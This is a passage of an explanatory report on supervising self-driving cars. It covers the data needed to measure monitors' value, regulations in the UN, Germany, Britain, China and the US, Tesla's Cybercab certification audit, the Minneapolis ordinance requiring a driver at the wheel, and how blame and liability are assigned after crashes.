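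Detailed logs could reduce the distance required. Each time a monitor stepped in, engineers could simulate what the car would have done otherwise and count the crashes the monitor prevented or caused. The simulation has to predict how other people would have reacted, so engineers should check it against cases in which nobody intervened. They would also need to log every answer remote staff gave the car, or they might credit the software with a person's decision.

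Teoh and colleagues ask for simpler data that would help every study of this kind. They want companies to report their miles each month by place and by whether a supervisor was in the car, remote or absent. They also want each crash report to state who or what was driving just before the impact. Researchers could then use Waymo's city-by-city move to driverless service as a useful experiment, comparing each city before and after the change with cities where operators were still aboard.

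## What the law asks of the human and who answers for a crash

Lawmakers have had to assign duties to human co-pilots without knowing how many crashes those people prevent. Some rules require a person to watch the road the whole time, while others let them look away as long as they can take over. German law sets duties for a supervisor in an office, and a passenger in a driverless taxi usually has no driving duties. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

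| Duty | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road throughout | UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance | In force since September 2024 |
| Be ready to take over | German Road Traffic Act, 2017 amendment | In force |
| Be ready to take over | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Be ready to take over, if the system needs a person | UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026; expected to take effect in January 2027 |
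| Be ready to take over, if the system needs a person | China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| Supervise from a distance | German Road Traffic Act, 2021 amendment | In force |
| Supervise from a distance | US federal guidance on remote assistance | Planned, and voluntary |
| None for the passenger | California's rules for driverless cars | In force; police notices to companies since July 2026 |

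### Watching the road throughout

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems in Europe and in other countries that apply UN vehicle rules. In the proposal for the regulation, UNECE (2024), the UN commission responsible for these rules, wrote that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must constantly monitor the road and the system.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, objects to later UN rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. In its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the council's automation specialist Frank Mütze argues that the car takes over more of the driving while the person keeps all the legal responsibility. The experiments and camera studies support his concern about drivers' attention. But relaxing the driver's duty would not help while the car still misses hazards, because nobody would have to notice them.

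Drivers also have to make up for weaknesses in the system that they cannot read about. The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026, and the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). An EU-wide vote on the system was due in October.

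### Taking over when the car asks

Since 2017, German law has let the driver of a Level 3 car turn their attention away from the traffic. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that they must. A burst tyre is obvious, but after a crash a court would have to decide whether an unusual noise was obvious to somebody watching a film.

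Britain's Act creates a legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who sits at the controls while an approved system drives. Prosecutors cannot charge this person with offences that arise from the way the car drives itself, but the user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car issues a takeover request, the person legally becomes the driver when the allotted time runs out, whether or not they have touched the wheel.

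Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second gives a person ten seconds to take over, but they take twelve. For the last 60 metres, the law treats them as the driver even though they are not yet driving. The Act therefore also requires the car to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. Private motorists can't rely on this protection until the government has put the scheme into effect and approved a car.

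The UN adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two parallel texts. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under UN rules, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States and China, which must write it into their own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure for UN regulations, which takes at least six months.

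GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists proposals to change the handover rules that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted for a meeting in Sydney in October. Under these proposals, a hand on the steering wheel would no longer count as a sign that a person is ready. The person would have to be in a position to use the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The car would gradually reduce its steering and braking, and if the person was not engaged when the time ran out, it would cancel the handover and come to a safe stop.

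Requiring a response is better than checking eyes and hands, because some drivers in Victor's track experiments crashed while looking at the obstacle. The proposals would also make the car stop any film on its own screen when the handover begins, but this would not affect a film on the person's phone.

China is writing more detailed requirements. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the mandatory national standard will cover Levels 3 and 4 and strengthen user training to prevent misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete and going through approval by late June. Until it takes effect, much depends on permits and local rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, for example, holds the driver responsible if there is one, and otherwise the car's owner or manager,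 who can claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

### Supervising from an office

Germany's 2021 amendment lets Level 4 cars operate in approved areas if a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly, but approves or rejects manoeuvres it proposes when stuck, switches the system off if necessary, responds to fault signals and contacts the passengers after a safe stop. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody. Like the American companies' assurances, this safeguard depends on the car recognising when a human's answer is wrong, which the Waymo in Austin failed to do when it was given the wrong answer about the school bus.

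The technical supervisor assists the car remotely but does not drive it. Germany has allowed remote driving since December 2025 under a separate ordinance, as a five-year trial.

Laws like these depend on definitions that specialists have not settled. Shi and colleagues point out that the SAE standard allows a remote driver to sit inside the car, as long as they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls. Other definitions place the remote driver outside the vehicle. An employee who steers from the passenger seat with a handheld controller would be a remote driver only under the SAE definition, and might have no duties under a law that used another one.

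In October, Britain proposed that the UN group first agree on four categories: disabling the automated system remotely, managing a fleet, assisting a car and driving it. The group could then set requirements, including what a car must do when expected help doesn't arrive. The European Commission separately proposed that companies have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Both proposals would address events like San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo's cars waited in a queue for answers.

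In the United States, NHTSA is only collecting comments on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Meanwhile, companies set their own limits on network delay, as their replies to Senator Markey showed.

California regulates the company more than the person. A safety operator in a test car must monitor it and be able to take control immediately, but a passenger in a driverless taxi has no such duty. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue the company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict its permit. In November, the department banned Waymo from motorways, which affected the company far more than a ticket would have.

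### A car with no controls to take over

On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla's Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the cars have no permanently attached manual controls or mirrors.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. In Europe, a vehicle needs approval before it can carry passengers. A company whose car doesn't meet an American standard can apply for an exemption, which covers only a limited number of vehicles a year. According to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox took the slower route of petitioning NHTSA and won approval in July. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab complies with every applicable standard.

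The dispute is over the word "applicable". If a standard specifies how a brake pedal must work, a car without a pedal might violate it, or the standard might not apply. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on the second reading. It sent Tesla 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that the public version of the company's answer contains no information. Stanciuc reports that the Department of Transportation has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for automated vehicles, which could settle part of the question for future cars.

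The audit concerns the vehicle's certification, so its result would not establish whether the software drives safely or whether the car is dangerous.

Removing the controls means a drunk or frightened passenger can't grab the wheel, and nobody can expect a passenger to take over at short notice. But it also removes one way to move a stuck car. Police officers and firefighters have driven Waymos out of the way at emergencies, but they couldn't drive a Cybercab unless Tesla gave them controls to attach. Otherwise, they would have to wait for a remote driver, who depends on a wireless connection, or have the car pushed or towed.

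### The Minneapolis proposal

In September 2026, four Minneapolis council members proposed an ordinance requiring every commercial driverless car to have a licensed driver behind the wheel with "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). A Cybercab without these controls could not comply. Companies would also need a licence from the city and would have to pay the driver at least the minimum wage.

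Robin Wonsley, one of the sponsors, cited Waymos that had blocked emergency crews, caused traffic jams and passed school buses. The sponsors also wanted to protect the income of the city's thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. Jamal Osman, another council member, argued that drivers spend their earnings locally, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley", as MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) reports.

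Waymo called the ordinance a "de facto ban", which is plausible given the cost of a monitor. For illustration, if a monitor earns $16 an hour and the car completes two rides an hour, the wage adds $8 to each ride. The company would have to pay for a person as well as the sensors, and would lose much of its reason to offer the service.

MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, told a public hearing that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly and that he might choose a driverless car instead. The article also describes a Tesla owner whose car had tried to drive into a deep ditch near roadworks, and speakers who cited Waymo's lower crash rates. A paid monitor might discriminate less than a driver who can cancel, because the company would assign the ride. But that would not help Salisbury if the ordinance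 kept the service out of the city.

The cycling group BikeMN takes this concern about access seriously but still wants driverless cars introduced cautiously and in phases. Its *connected and autonomous vehicles policy position* argues that automated systems should be better than the average human driver and that safety standards should pay more attention to people outside the car.

The safety argument for a monitor is stronger for stuck cars than for crashes. A person at the wheel could follow an officer's signals, wait for a school bus and move the car out of an ambulance's way. Preventing a rare collision is harder because attention fades when little happens, and a driving licence and a minimum wage don't keep a monitor alert. A monitor would probably be most useful in a company's first winters in Minneapolis, when its software has had little exposure to local snow.

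The employment argument for requiring a monitor doesn't depend on safety, since a monitor who prevented no crashes would still have a job. Evidence about safety therefore cannot settle whether the city should require one. Paying displaced drivers directly, perhaps from a fee on each ride, would address their lost income without putting anyone in the car.

The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. Frey's office called it "a back door ban" and warned that it would provoke the state into overriding the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). On 15 October, seven members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed (MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026)). Supporters plan to try again. Minnesota has no specific law on driverless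 cars, and politicians disagree about whether the state's ordinary traffic laws allow them.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this comparison, the operator takes on the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

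Elish developed the idea from cases such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Hand-picked cases like these can show how blame shifts, but not how often. Blame doesn't always fall on a worker. Regulators and the public blamed Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although that car had nobody at the wheel to blame.

An owner who supervises a Level 2 car fits Elish's description only in part. The owner has a great deal of control, since they can brake at any moment, but none over how the car monitors attention or which obstacles it ignores. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, the driver had been using Autopilot and was pressing the accelerator while reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67% of the fault. He took most of the blame, as Elish would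 expect, but this did not shield Tesla, which was assigned the other 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

Other cases never get that far because outsiders can't tell what the car did. Popa describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that driver assistance was on, but the company blacked out the crash descriptions and software versions, so outsiders can't judge whether the driver or the system stopped the car.

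The Uber crash in Tempe fits Elish's argument best. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. She could have braked, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment for a failure with several causes. An employer usually has to pay civil damages for an employee's negligence at work, but it cannot take on the employee's criminal sentence.

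A remote assistant who gives wrong advice has even less control, because the car does the driving and Waymo decides how the question is worded and how much the car relies on the answer. Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences, so Waymo is legally responsible for passing the school bus in Austin, not the assistant who gave the wrong answer. The assistant's name never became public. On this evidence, Elish's claim doesn't hold for traffic penalties against remote assistants, though they can still face consequences at work.

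If the car had hit a child, prosecutors could have asked whether the agent was criminally negligent. Courts have rarely had to decide how carefully a person must look before responding to a request from a stranger's car.

### Where liability has moved to the company

German law makes the registered keeper of a car liable for injuries without proof of fault. For a robotaxi, the keeper is normally the company that runs it. When an automated system was driving, the limit on compensation for deaths and injuries is €10 million, twice the usual amount. A human driver must also pay unless they can show that they were not at fault. A technical supervisor, who works remotely, has more protection than a driver because the injured person has to prove the supervisor was at fault.

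In Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer of an approved self-driving car to compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims would not have to find out whether the software, the owner or a supplier had caused the crash. The protection will apply only once the government approves such cars.

New EU product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They count software as a product and let courts order a company to disclose evidence. That could help the family of someone killed in a newer Level 2 car, whose maker would otherwise hold most of the records. The rules do not specify how a court should divide the blame between a distracted driver and a system that allowed the distraction.

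Responsibility is also unclear when one company builds the car and another supplies the driving system. British officials have suggested that the UN might approve driving systems separately from cars, but they listed unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. A remote assistant may work for a third company in another country. If an assistant in the Philippines gave the wrong answer and somebody died in Texas, American police might struggle to question the assistant, so the victim's family would have good practical reasons to sue the robotaxi company instead.
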